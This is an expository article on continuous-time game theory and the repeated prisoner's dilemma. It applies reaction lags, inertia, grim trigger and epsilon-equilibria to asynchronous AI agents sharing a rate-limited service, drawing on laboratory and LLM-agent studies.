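# Continuous-time game theory and cooperation among asynchronous AI agents

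## Repeated games, rounds and agents that act at their own pace

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Most of its results on cooperation come from repeated games, in which the same players meet in numbered rounds, choose at the same moment and learn the result before the next round begins. Continuous-time game theory has no rounds, so players may change course at any instant, and gains and losses build up over time. The difference now matters in practice because companies run artificial intelligence (AI) agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. These agents meet on shared servers, in markets and in codebases without taking turns, so one agent may change its behaviour while another is still working out a reply.

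### The prisoner's dilemma, once, in rounds and over time

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a conflict between private advantage and joint benefit. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets R, and if both defect, each gets P. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, with T > R > P > S.

This invented example shows what the letters mean. Two agents, A and B, work for different companies and share an online service that limits how many requests it answers. Each agent can hold back, sending only the requests it needs, or flood the service. The payoffs are the useful answers each agent gets per second, with A's listed first.

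| | B holds back | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | R = 10, R = 10 | S = 0, T = 14 |
| **A floods** | T = 14, S = 0 | P = 4, P = 4 |

By flooding, A gets 14 instead of 10 if B doesn't flood, and 4 instead of 0 if B does. The same holds for B, so both flood and get 4, though each would have got 10 if neither had flooded.

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had laboratory volunteers play a dilemma with these same payoffs, the easiest of four versions, in three forms. Every game lasted 60 seconds. In the one-shot form, players could not see each other's choices until the minute ended, and only their final choices determined the payoff. In the stepped form, the minute was divided into equal subperiods, and players learned each other's choices only at the end of each subperiod. In the continuous form, players could switch at any time, saw each other's switches within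 about 50 milliseconds, and earned a flow payoff, which accrues at a rate set by the players' current actions.

A player's total in the continuous form is the integral of that rate over the minute. Suppose A and B both hold back for 45 seconds, then A floods, and B responds by flooding 5 seconds later. A collects 45 × 10 + 5 × 14 + 10 × 4 = 560 answers and B collects 490. Each would have collected 600 if neither had flooded, so A lost 40 answers by flooding. If A had waited until second 55, B's response would have taken effect only as the minute ended, and A would have collected 55 × 10 + 5 × 14 = 620. The 5 seconds are B's reaction lag, written τ, which is the time between one player's change of action and the moment the other's response takes effect.

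### What counts as a stable outcome

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the single-shot dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to flood. If A alone switched to holding back, A's payoff would drop from 4 to 0.

In a repeated game, an agent that floods in one round can be punished in the next, but this threat does not keep the players cooperating when they know the number of rounds. Backward induction, which solves a game from its last move, shows why. In the last of 10 rounds, both agents flood because no later round remains in which to punish them. Nothing done in round 9 can then change round 10, so both flood in round 9 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Rasmusen (2005) adds in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* that mutual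 defection in every round is the only Nash outcome of the finitely repeated dilemma, so even threats that nobody would want to carry out cannot sustain cooperation.

Such threats matter in games without a known end, and game theorists exclude them by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player gains by deviating from their strategy at any point the game could reach, including points the strategies would never lead to. Two patient agents who both play tit-for-tat (hold back first, then copy the other's last choice) are in Nash equilibrium, but the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect. If A floods once, the two agents take turns flooding forever, and B averages (14 + 0)/2 = 7 per round. B could have had 10 per round by continuing to hold back.

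Grim trigger passes. Under this strategy an agent holds back until the other floods, then floods for good. The punishment is credible because an agent facing permanent flooding does best to flood too. To see when it deters, let δ be the present worth of one unit of payoff that arrives a round later. Holding back for ever is worth R/(1 − δ). Flooding now is worth T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation survives when the former is at least as large as the latter, which rearranges to

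δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 4/10. A constant chance that the game ends after each round has the same effect as impatience, so agents who otherwise weigh the future fully can cooperate if the chance of another round is at least 40 per cent. Rasmusen separates this case from a game that must stop before some known date. If either agent's job might finish at any moment, with the same probability each round, the expected remaining time is the same whenever they meet. But if the service must shut by midnight, the remaining time shrinks to zero and backward induction applies again.

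Grim trigger supports cooperation, but the folk theorem shows that many other outcomes are possible. Sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on that player. In the example, B can force A down to 4, so the two agents could take turns flooding and average 7 each, with grim trigger as the penalty for breaking the pattern. They could also both flood for ever. The theorem leaves open whether real agents will cooperate, and Lagunoff and Matsui (1996), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, complain that the theory of infinitely repeated games "offers little predictive content".

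These ideas are hard to carry over to continuous time, partly because there is no next moment in which to begin a punishment, so strategies need special definitions. The simplest approach is to divide the interval into rounds as long as the reaction lag. A one-minute game between agents that react in a tenth of a second then becomes a game of 600 rounds, and backward induction still leads to flooding in all of them. Friedman and Oprea point out that other models of the same situation predict cooperation from start to finish, and still others predict almost anything. The right prediction depends on assumptions about timing that are easy to miss when the game is described in rounds.

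### Four features of timing

If two agents choose at the same instant once a minute, each can move once a minute, needs a minute to answer the other, keeps its choice for a minute, and can't see the other's new choice before making its own. When agents don't act in rounds, any of these conditions can change without the others.

How often an agent may move differs from how long it takes to respond. Agent B might be free to reset its request rate ten times a second but receive its usage report only every 30 seconds. If A floods just after a report, B takes half a minute to react. B could also see the flood at once but be unable to respond because it has already launched a ten-minute batch job that it cannot cancel. Theorists call this inertia, meaning that an agent cannot change its action for some time after a given moment. In James Bergin and Bentley MacLeod's model, which Friedman and Oprea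 summarise, no player can reverse an action within a short time ε, and the analysis then lets ε shrink towards zero.

Even when two agents choose equally often, it matters whether they choose at the same time. If A and B both choose once a minute, at the same moment, A can flood for 60 seconds before B can respond, gaining 60 × 4 = 240 extra answers. If B's schedule runs half a minute behind A's, B responds after 30 seconds and the gain falls to 120. B also knows when it chooses what A will be doing for the next 30 seconds, which players in a simultaneous round don't know.

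Lagunoff and Matsui treat simultaneous rounds as one case of a wider model in which payoffs flow continuously and opportunities to move arrive at fixed or random dates. In the standard repeated game, all players can move on the same dates. In an alternating-move game, they take turns. In the random version, opportunities arrive at an average rate λ and each goes to player i with probability pᵢ, so player i can revise its action at rate λpᵢ and two players never move at once. The model is convenient, but because an action stands until the player's next opportunity, λpᵢ determines three things that are separate in real systems: how often the player moves, how long it must keep an action and how soon, on average, it can reply.

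"Faster interaction" can mean a lower interest rate, a shorter period during which actions stay fixed, or a shorter delay before players receive accumulated information. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows that all three changes have the same effect when players observe each other's actions perfectly. When observation is imperfect, treating them as a single change can mislead, so each needs to be analyzed separately.

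### Where the delays of AI agents come from

Language models differ widely in speed. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) timed five of them choosing actions in a multiplayer shooting game, with extended thinking switched off. The median decision took 64.5 milliseconds for Gemma-4 E4B, a small model on a local processor, and about fifty times as long, 3.2 seconds, for Gemini-3.1 Pro, which the researchers reached over the internet. Most tests of several agents don't show this difference because the game waits until every model has answered. *ROAR* ran the game and each agent in separate threads, so the game kept moving while the agents decided. At the faster of its two settings, the game advanced every 40 milliseconds, or about eighty steps during a typical Gemini decision.

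What an agent does while it deliberates then affects everyone's payoff. In Wang and colleagues' game, a player with no new decision stands still, whereas in the games that *The World Won't Wait* (2026) describes, the agent's previous command stays in force. On the shared service, an agent that goes idle while thinking would hold back by default, but one whose last setting persists may keep flooding the service long after it has seen a reason to stop. Designers rarely specify this behaviour for robots, according to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026).

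The delay also grows with every step of a task. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* approximates the time for one decision as N(t_model + t_tool + t_net), where N is the number of calls and the other terms are the time each call takes for the model, the tool and the network. Tool time is the most erratic of the three. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of about 430,000 tool calls by the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, from the everyday work of 43 developers. An average request took 4.3 minutes and nearly nine model calls. Tool calls lasted anywhere from milliseconds to hours, and the 4 per cent that ran longer than a minute took up 85 per cent of all tool time. Such an agent may usually answer a rival within seconds but then not answer for an hour during a long software build. Its average reaction lag would therefore be a poor guide to how much a rival could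 gain by flooding at the right moment.

Networks can delay both an agent's action and the news of it. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), two agents play through a central server, so an agent's change of action reaches the server late, and news of it reaches the other agent later still.

The agents also don't share a clock. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents to networks of computers, where each machine has its own memory and speed and there is no common record of the current state. Agents can act on outdated information and overwrite one another's work. According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), even a single model observes only tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes), not elapsed time.

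In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a job contract within four to six minutes, with each message using up the time a person would take to say it. Agents told the limit only at the start closed 12 of 300 deals, while agents also told the remaining time at every turn closed 97. When the limit was a number of turns instead, at least 98 per cent of negotiations ended in agreement, so the model could bargain and count turns. Most negotiations failed even with the countdown, so ignorance of the time cannot be the whole explanation. An odd implication for game theory is that an agent that cannot tell second 45 from second 55 will find it hard to time a last-moment defection, or to foresee one.

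### Agents that listen while they think

Much of the reaction lag comes from how developers train and run language models, which read, think, reply or call a tool, and then repeat. The thinking can take minutes, and *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) notes that the agent receives no new information during that time. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction without retraining the model. Their system, AsyncLLM, runs several copies of one model side by side as coroutines, routines that can pause and wake one another. Each copy writes to its own block of memory and can read the others' blocks while they are still being written. In the video game *Doom*, a background "thinker" chooses a course of action, such as turning until a certain enemy is in the sights, while a faster routine picks the control for each frame. This agent reacted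 much faster than a sequential agent built on the same model and kept the benefit of reasoning.

A system-monitoring test measured how much accuracy an agent loses by answering sooner. The agent read logs from running software and had to identify faults such as memory leaks. A sequential agent that answered after reading everything got 21 of 34 tasks right. The AsyncLLM version got 19 right after an average of 55 per cent of the events, and a sequential agent allowed to answer early got 16 right after 59 per cent. With so few tasks, the differences in accuracy mean little, and the time saved is the more reliable result. The result also depended on careful instructions. Without a paragraph in the prompt that restricted it to resource problems and limited its reasoning, the larger model reasoned at length about irrelevant log entries, fell behind the live stream and scored below 10 per cent.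 Agents that wrote their own coroutines did well in one *Doom* scenario and poorly in another.

None of these tests included an opponent that adapts. The design still affects τ, because an agent can reply before it finishes reasoning. Yakushev and colleagues warn that the quick routine may do something harmful before slower reasoning can intervene. On the shared service, an agent could flood in retaliation for a burst of traffic that slower reasoning would have shown to be innocent.

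AsyncLLM lets an agent respond sooner, but in a group conversation an agent must also judge when to act. Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, built an agent that does this and placed it among human players in 21 online games of Mafia, in which a secret minority tries to survive while the group debates whom to vote out. A language model serves as a scheduler and repeatedly decides whether to speak or wait. A second call composes the message only if the scheduler chooses to speak. Timing matters in this game because the most talkative players were the most likely to be voted out.

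The agent sent 4.28 messages per daytime phase, compared with 4.54 for humans, and its pauses were similar to theirs. This similarity is partly built in, because under the scheduler's instructions the agent should speak more when its share of messages falls below an equal one and less when it rises above. Players identified the agent 59.6 per cent of the time, while guessing among the seven or so other players would have succeeded about 15 per cent of the time. Its wording may have made it easier to identify than its timing did, since its messages were over twice as long as human ones and players rated its timing above its general resemblance to a person. To imitate typing, the agent also held each finished message for about one second per word and did not change it in response to what others wrote in the meantime. A typical message therefore reached the group about ten seconds after the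 agent had last read the conversation.

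## What a strategy means when there is no next moment

In a game with rounds, grim trigger is easy to follow. If A floods in round 7, B floods from round 8 onwards. In continuous time, B should flood "immediately after" A does, but no instant comes immediately after another. If A floods at second 30 and B plans to start punishing at second 30.001, B could start earlier, at 30.0005, and halving the gap again always gives an earlier time. A set of times is well-ordered if every non-empty subset has an earliest member. Numbered rounds are well-ordered, but the real line is not, and *Continuous Time Game Theory* (Stinchcombe, 2013) traces the field's difficulties to this difference. There is also no last instant before second 30, so a strategy that copies "what the other was doing just before" can fail to specify an action.

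### Many courses of play, or none

In *Agreements of Continuous-Time Games*, Panov (2022) recounts an example from Bergin and MacLeod's *Continuous Time Repeated Games* (1993). Applied to the shared service, the example has both agents hold back at time 0. At any later time, each agent holds back if both have held back at every earlier moment, and otherwise floods the service. This strategy is grim trigger, and permanent cooperation is consistent with it.

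Now suppose that both agents hold back up to and including second 20 and flood at every moment after that. At second 20 or earlier, nobody has flooded yet, so both should hold back. At any later moment, such as second 20.001, both have already been flooding, so both should flood. Neither agent ever breaks the rule, because the flooding has no first moment. In a game with rounds, there would be a first round with flooding, and whoever flooded in that round would be breaking the rule.

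The switch could come at any other second. If it comes at second t of a one-minute game, each agent collects 10t + 4(60 − t) = 240 + 6t answers, so the same two strategies are consistent with any total from 240 to 600. Testing for an equilibrium means comparing a player's payoff from its strategy with its payoff from deviating, and these strategies don't determine the first payoff.

Other pairs of strategies allow no course of play. *Four Essays on Decision and Game Theory* (Kern, 2014) gives an example in a chapter written with Carlos Alós-Ferrer. Both agents start by holding back. After that, each floods if nobody has ever flooded, and otherwise holds back. In rounds, both would flood in round 2 and never again. In continuous time, they can't hold back forever, because the rule would then require them to flood. But they can't flood at, say, second 10 either, because the rule allows that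 only if nobody has flooded earlier, in which case both should already have been flooding at second 5.

An example from Stinchcombe translates into fairly natural behaviour, whereas these rules look contrived. Agent A is an opportunist. It floods if B has been holding back for some stretch just before, however short, and otherwise holds back. Agent B retaliates. It floods if A has been flooding for some such stretch, and otherwise holds back. If they play in rounds, they repeat a cycle of four: both hold back, A floods alone, both flood, B floods alone. As the rounds get shorter, the agents switch ever faster, which game theorists call chattering, but A still spends half its time flooding. In continuous time, no course of play obeys both rules.

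Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2005), in *Trees and Extensive Forms*, describe the defect as a problem of consistency. The rules of a continuous-time game are complete, since they specify who may do what at every moment. But some combinations of permitted choices don't produce a definite outcome, and players can't evaluate a strategy without knowing what outcome it leads to.

### Ever finer grids

Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, treat continuous time as "discrete time, but with a grid that is infinitely fine". They play two strategies in rounds of a tenth of a second, then a hundredth, and so on, and take the limit of the results as the outcome. Two grim triggers produce unbroken cooperation on every grid and therefore in the limit, so the strange switch at second 20 disappears. If A departs from its strategy and floods at second 30, B replies at 30.1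 on the first grid and at 30.01 on the second. In the limit, B also moves at second 30 but still after A, so a move and the reply to it can occur in order at the same instant.

The method requires strategies whose results converge to the same limit whichever grids one uses. In *Strategies in Stochastic Continuous-Time Games*, Kamada and Rao (2023) review Simon and Stinchcombe's three conditions. The first puts an upper bound on how many times a strategy can make a player move in any finite period, which rules out chattering. The second requires a strategy to lead to a definite course of action if the other players make no further moves. Kern's rule fails this second condition because an agent using it has no consistent course of action even against a partner that always holds back.

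The third condition, a form of continuity, requires a player to respond in the same way to two histories that contain the same moves at very slightly different times. For instance, an agent may not forgive a flood at exactly second 30 and punish one at second 30.001, since the result would then depend on whether the grid includes second 30. Simon and Stinchcombe need this condition only to connect the outcome with games played in rounds, not to make it unique.

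The bound on moves rules out some strategies that are easy to describe, such as copying every switch a rival makes, however many there are.

### Inertia, and then its removal

Bergin and MacLeod start from a different restriction, which Rosu (2006) restates in *Multi-Stage Game Theory in Continuous Time*. At every moment, and after every history, a player must keep to some action for some positive length of time, whatever the others do meanwhile. That length can be a microsecond, and it can differ between players and from one moment to the next.

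With inertia, every pair of strategies produces exactly one course of play, built up piece by piece. At time 0, each strategy fixes its agent's action for some period, so both agents' behaviour is settled until the shorter period ends. Both strategies then fix the next stretch based on the history so far. Infinitely many stretches might fit before some moment, for example by ending after 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 of a minute and so on. Everything before the full minute is then settled, and inertia starts a new stretch from there.

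Grim trigger in its original form violates inertia, because there is no period after second 30, however short, in which B would ignore a flood. B can instead use a delayed version and flood half a second after A does. Two agents with this strategy cooperate throughout. They can't both start flooding at second 20, because each floods only half a second after the other does.

Rosu points out that rivals can exploit the delay. If B takes half a second to respond, A can collect 0.5 × 4 = 2 extra answers in that time. Giving all players the same inertia doesn't help, since that amounts to going back to rounds.

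Bergin and MacLeod therefore complete the set of strategies by adding limits, much as the real numbers complete the fractions. The sequence 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on approaches √2, which is not a fraction, so mathematicians add it as a new number. Similarly, B's strategy can be the limit of a sequence of responses with delays of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a second and so on. Each response leads to a definite course of play, and the outcome is the limit of those courses. As the delays shrink, A's gain from flooding approaches zero.

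To apply this to a financial market, Rosu had to add two things. The first is a bound on the number of moves, borrowed from Simon and Stinchcombe. A buyer who arrives at time t accepts the price on offer just before t, but there would be no such price if a seller had changed it infinitely often in the preceding second. The second is a way for the remaining traders to respond immediately when a trader sells and leaves at time t. Rosu stops the clock, so that several stages of the game take place one after another at the same t.

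Others have loosened the requirement or moved it elsewhere. In Bergin's *A model of strategic behaviour in repeated games* (1992), the length of a player's commitment depends on how play is developing, so there is no minimum reaction time. Kern objects to banning strategies at all, because it is odd to forbid a plan when the player may make each of the choices in it. Banning strategies for technical reasons might also remove a profitable deviation, so that a profile counts as an equilibrium only because of the ban.

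Alós-Ferrer and Kern (2015), in *Repeated games in continuous time as extensive form games*, put the inertia into the rules of the game instead. Each player chooses an action and how long to wait before reconsidering it. When the wait ends, the player may switch. If one player switches, those who didn't may react at once, even if their own waits haven't run out, and then everyone chooses a new waiting time. Players can react only after someone has switched. The decision times are therefore well-ordered even though time is continuous, and every combination of strategies leads to exactly one outcome without banning any strategies.

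Panov avoids pairing strategies by using an "agreement", which lists a path for everyone to follow, a second path to follow if one player leaves the first, a third if somebody leaves the second, and so on. A player then only has to compare the agreed path with the results of deviating alone while the others follow the agreement. For grim trigger, the agreed path is cooperation, so the comparison doesn't include a joint slide into flooding at second 20.

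### What an equilibrium in the limit means on a real clock

Backward induction rules out cooperation in a one-minute game on every grid, however fine, but both main frameworks allow it in the limit. The concept of ε-equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by deviating, reconciles the two results.

If rounds last Δ seconds and both agents use grim trigger, an agent that floods only in the last round gains (T − R)Δ = 4Δ answers, and no time remains to punish it. An agent that starts flooding k rounds before the last also gains 4Δ at first, but it then loses (R − P)Δ = 6Δ in each of the k rounds that follow and ends up worse off. No deviation gains more than 4Δ, which is 0.4 answers out of 600 when rounds last a tenth of a second. Stinchcombe makes the same point with payoffs of 4, 3, 0 and −1. Every exact equilibrium of that game gives both players a payoff of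 0, but cooperation is an ε-equilibrium whenever ε exceeds the length of a round.

Simon and Stinchcombe prove that the connection holds in both directions:

- Take a series of ε-equilibria on finer and finer grids, with ε shrinking to zero. If they approach a continuous-time strategy profile in the right sense, that profile is an exact equilibrium of the continuous game.
- Take any subgame-perfect equilibrium of the continuous game and any positive ε. Under weak conditions, every sufficiently fine grid has an ε-equilibrium within ε of it.

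Bergin and MacLeod prove a corresponding theorem for inertial strategies. A profile in the completed set is a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when, for every sequence of inertial profiles converging to it, the most any player could gain by deviating shrinks to zero.

So if cooperation is an equilibrium in continuous time, agents on a real clock give up very little by cooperating. How reassuring this is depends on whether they care about such small losses. The 0.4 answers are trivial beside 600, but in the last tenth of a second an agent can get 1.4 answers by flooding and only 1 by holding back, so an agent that weighs its options afresh at that point can gain 40 per cent by flooding. In *Time Flies*, Cheikbossian, Meloso and Sekeris raise a related doubt, that there may always be a time so close to the end that nobody can react.

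The frameworks also differ in how many outcomes they allow. According to Cheikbossian and colleagues, only cooperation survives in the prisoner's dilemma under Simon and Stinchcombe's framework. Bergin and MacLeod's earlier working paper, *Renegotiation Proof Equilibria in Continuous Time Games* (1989), finds a set of equilibria roughly as large as the folk theorem's.

### Random events and the order of time

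Inertia causes problems when the surroundings change at random. Suppose the capacity of the shared service fluctuates, and an agent wants to cut its requests the moment capacity falls below some level. If capacity follows a Brownian motion, a continuous random path that fluctuates on every timescale, it may cross that level within any period, however short. An agent committed for even a microsecond might miss the crossing. The same problem arises in Kamada and Rao's model of forest owners who decide when to cut trees whose growth is random.

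Two other conditions can replace inertia. A strategy is traceable if it gives the agent some consistent course of action whenever the others stop moving. It is frictional if it never makes the agent move infinitely often in a finite time, though the number of moves can depend on chance and on what others do. If every agent's strategy meets both conditions, the strategies determine a single course of play with probability one.

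Inertia neither implies these conditions nor follows from them. An agent that moves after 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 of a minute and so on has inertia but isn't frictional. An agent that waits for its rival's first move, at time t, and then moves once, at time 2t, is traceable and frictional but has no inertia, because the rival could move arbitrarily early. Kamada and Rao also show that at most one agent may use a weaker form of frictionality, which limits its moves only when the others move finitely often. This lets them model an oil refinery that processes every batch as soon as a well delivers it.

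Random events create a further problem, since some strategies lead to behaviour so irregular that its average payoff is undefined. Kamada and Rao exclude such strategies with a third condition, called calculability. If they took the simpler approach of allowing this behaviour and assigning it a very low payoff, players could threaten each other with it, and under some conditions that threat would sustain any behaviour as an equilibrium.

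Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, shows that without such restrictions, the theory for a large class of games with random events, in which players' actions form paths through time, is well-posed if and only if the time axis is essentially well-ordered. This condition depends on the order of the moments, not on how closely they are packed. Kern notes that the moments 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, together with 0, already cause a problem because none of them comes first after 0. If the moments are instead 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, there are just as many, but each has a next one, where a strategy can always specify what to do. Since ordinary continuous time does not meet the condition, Rapsch proposes a looser model built on limits of well-posed games, with an extended time axis that allows several reactions at the same clock reading.

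### Software and faster rivals

A program acts on the ticks of a clock, so its moments of decision are well-ordered and none of these paradoxes can occur in practice. Two grim-trigger programs that start by holding back will keep holding back, and two programs with Kern's rule will flood for one tick and then stop. Continuous time is therefore an approximation for software, and the choice between frameworks depends on which differences one can safely ignore.

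Simon and Stinchcombe refine one grid for all players. That suits agents that a single scheduler runs at short, equal intervals, but it does not allow one agent to be faster than another. Bergin and MacLeod let each player have its own delay, but completing the set of strategies then allows those delays to shrink to zero. When speed differences last, it is better to skip that step and keep the actual delays. If the quickest and slowest models from the shooting game shared the service and reacted as fast as they did there, the quickest could gain up to 3.2 × 4 = 12.8 answers by flooding before the slowest replied, while the slowest could gain only about 0.26.

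It also matters whether an agent can be interrupted. An agent locked into a batch job has inertia in Bergin and MacLeod's sense. An agent that keeps listening while it works, as AsyncLLM does, is closer to Alós-Ferrer and Kern's players, who can stop waiting when another player moves. Even that model is slightly too optimistic about software, since it assumes that reacting takes no time. People have inertia too, and Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, had to develop new laboratory methods to eliminate it.

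A faster clock also undermines randomness as a defence. In matching pennies, two players each choose between two options. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. In a single round, each can toss a coin and be sure of winning half the time on average. In continuous time, a player can also randomise when to switch, which Rosu models as a constant chance of switching per unit of time.

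Rainer and Solan (2023), in *Guessing a Random Function and Repeated Games in Continuous Time*, show that randomising does not protect a player from a rival who can react quickly enough. Aqua wants her action to differ from Bard's, and Bard wants his to match hers. Aqua may randomise however she likes, but she reacts with some delay, so her plan is fixed between her moments of decision. Bard knows how she randomises but not the outcome. He divides time into intervals so short that Aqua's action stays constant through most of them. He watches her briefly at the start of each interval, then copies what he saw until the interval ends. With short enough intervals, he can match her at least 98 per cent of the time with a probability of at least 99 per cent, and he can bring both figures as close to 100 per cent as he wants.

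If Aqua picks one of two servers at random every second and Bard checks every hundredth of a second, he is wrong for at most about a hundredth of a second after each switch. Randomising therefore protects Aqua no better than announcing her choice in advance. In general, the lowest payoff that others can force on a player is the pure-strategy minmax, which is the lowest they could force with fixed actions in a single round. The result depends on who has the finer clock. If Aqua could choose hers after learning Bard's strategy, she would win almost all the time. When both must act on the same time grid, Stinchcombe finds that the only equilibrium is a coin toss in every round.

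In the prisoner's dilemma, this loss of secrecy does not harm a player, because flooding protects the player just as well when the rival expects it.

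## How the speed of reaction decides whether cooperation pays

With the payoffs used so far, an agent that floods the shared service gains 4 answers a second until its rival responds, and loses 6 a second after that. Whether an agent does better by cooperating depends on how long the rival takes to respond and how much time remains, and the result changes sharply when the agents know exactly when the game will end.

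### A game with no known end

Suppose the service may shut down permanently at any moment, with a constant chance r per second. The expected remaining time is always 1/r seconds, and a payoff due t seconds from now is weighted by exp(−rt), the probability that the game is still running. The formulas are the same if the agents discount future payoffs at rate r because they are impatient. Both agents use grim trigger, and each agent's response takes effect τ seconds after the other floods.

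If both hold back for good, each expects R/r. If A floods now, it gets T until B responds and P afterwards, which is worth

T(1 − exp(−rτ))/r + P exp(−rτ)/r.

Cooperation holds if R/r is at least as large. Multiplying by r and rearranging gives

exp(−rτ) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), or τ ≤ (1/r) ln((T − P)/(T − R)).

A cannot do better by waiting to flood, because its prospects are the same at every later moment. In the game with rounds, δ had to reach the ratio (T − R)/(T − P). Here exp(−rτ), the chance that the punishment ever arrives, must reach that ratio instead. Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2026) apply the same ratio to each player separately in *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players*, so a player with a stronger temptation must be more patient.

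Suppose the game lasts 60 seconds on average, with R = 10 and S = 0. For T = 14 and P = 4, the longest lag that cooperation can survive is 60 × ln(10/4), or about 55 seconds. It drops to about 34 seconds for T = 18 and P = 4, and to about 13 seconds for T = 18 and P = 8.

A lag of 55 seconds is tolerable even though the game lasts only 60 seconds on average, because 40 per cent of games last longer than 55 seconds, and those can be expected to run for another 60. A therefore expects 36 seconds of unanswered flooding and 24 seconds of punishment. It gains 36 × 4 = 144 extra answers from the flooding and loses 24 × 6 = 144 during the punishment, so it breaks even. Only the ratio of lag to expected length matters, so agents that share a service for an hour on average could tolerate a lag of 55 minutes.

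In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) used this kind of calculation to check the design of an experiment with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −2. If people take a second to react and each second counts as a round, cooperation is possible once the game lasts two seconds on average. The continuous formula lowers that minimum to 1.4 seconds because the game can stop partway through a second. The experiment's random-length games lasted 20 or 60 seconds on average, far above both minimums.

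When B's lag varies and A cannot tell what B is doing, whether cooperation pays depends on the average of exp(−rτ), the chance that B's punishment arrives before the game ends, rather than on the average lag. Suppose B answers within one second nine times out of ten and otherwise takes ten minutes. The average lag is about 61 seconds, which is above the 55-second limit, but the punishment still arrives in time about 89 per cent of the time, and cooperation needs only 40 per cent. If A can see that B has just started a ten-minute job, however, punishment is very unlikely to arrive in time, and A does better by flooding.

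### Three predictions for a known end

Now suppose both agents know that the game stops at second 60. If B will hold back until A floods, then by flooding with h seconds left, A gains (T − R)τ answers and then loses (R − P)(h − τ). Flooding therefore pays whenever h is less than τ(T − P)/(R − P). With a lag of 0.6 seconds, roughly the reaction time of people in Friedman and Oprea's experiment, flooding pays during the last second of the game if T is 14 and P is 4, and during the last three seconds if T is 18 and P is 8. A does best by flooding exactly one lag before the end. But B can work this out and plan to flood one lag before A does, A can anticipate that and plan to flood earlier still, and so on. Backward induction repeats this reasoning back to the start of the game and predicts flooding throughout, however short the lag.

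Simon and Stinchcombe let the lag shrink to zero first and reach the opposite prediction, that agents cooperate throughout. Under a cutoff strategy, an agent holds back until a chosen time, or until the other floods if that happens sooner, and then floods until the end. If reactions are instantaneous, both agents switch at the earlier of their two cutoffs. Each gets R before that moment and P after it, so choosing a later cutoff never lowers an agent's total and may raise it. Any cutoff before the end is therefore weakly dominated by cooperating to the end, meaning that it never does better and sometimes does worse.

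Simon and Stinchcombe discard weakly dominated strategies, then repeat the process on the strategies that remain. According to Friedman and Oprea, this leaves full cooperation as the only equilibrium outcome in games like the prisoner's dilemma. Without this deletion, permanent flooding would also be an equilibrium, even when reactions are instantaneous, because if B floods whatever A does, A can do no better than flood too.

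Bergin and MacLeod keep such equilibria, so their theory allows almost any outcome. For example, both agents might flood for 20 seconds and then hold back for 40, collecting 480 answers each, and flood permanently if either leaves this schedule. Because the penalty takes effect at once, neither agent gains by leaving. Bigoni and colleagues note that this folk-theorem result holds however short the game is. The two continuous-time theories therefore differ in which equilibria they keep.

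In all three theories, changing the payoffs doesn't change the prediction as long as the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. The size of the lag doesn't matter either, only whether it is positive or vanishingly small. Cheikbossian and colleagues object that the limit theories therefore imply an abrupt change in behaviour, whereas cooperation in Friedman and Oprea's experiment rose gradually as reactions became faster.

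### Why cooperating to the end is nearly the best plan

The economist Roy Radner found a way to make the size of the lag matter. He looked at how much a player could lose by following a simple plan that might not be the best one. Radner studied games played in rounds, and Friedman and Oprea adapted his argument to continuous time.

Set the length of the game to 1 and suppose B uses a cutoff u. A's best reply is to cut off cooperation at u − τ, because B's response then takes effect just when B was going to flood anyway. A collects

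R(u − τ) + Tτ + P(1 − u).

Suppose A instead plans to cooperate to the end and floods only in response to B. It gets R until u, then S for the length of its own lag, then P:

Ru + Sτ + P(1 − u − τ).

Subtracting this from the best reply's payoff gives A's loss, (T − R + P − S)τ. A gives up the extra T − R it could have earned before B reacted, and it earns S instead of P until it reacts to B. The loss doesn't depend on u, so it is the same whether B floods at second 20 or second 50. But A loses less if B floods right at the start or in the last moments.

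However, if A floods too early, at u − z with z longer than the lag τ, it loses (R − P)(z − τ) compared with its best reply, so each additional second adds R − P to the loss. These are A's totals in a 60-second game with T = 14, P = 4 and a lag of 0.6 seconds.

| B's cutoff | A's best reply | A cooperates to the end | A cuts off at second 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second 20 | 362.4 | 357.6 | 357.6 |
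| Second 50 | 542.4 | 537.6 | 426.0 |
| Never | 602.4 | 600.0 | 426.0 |

A never loses more than 4.8 answers by cooperating to the end, but it can lose more than 170 by cutting off at second 30. Cooperating to the end is therefore an ε-best reply to every cutoff when ε is at least (T − R + P − S)τ. If both agents follow this plan, neither floods first, and either could gain at most (T − R)τ, or 2.4 answers, by deviating.

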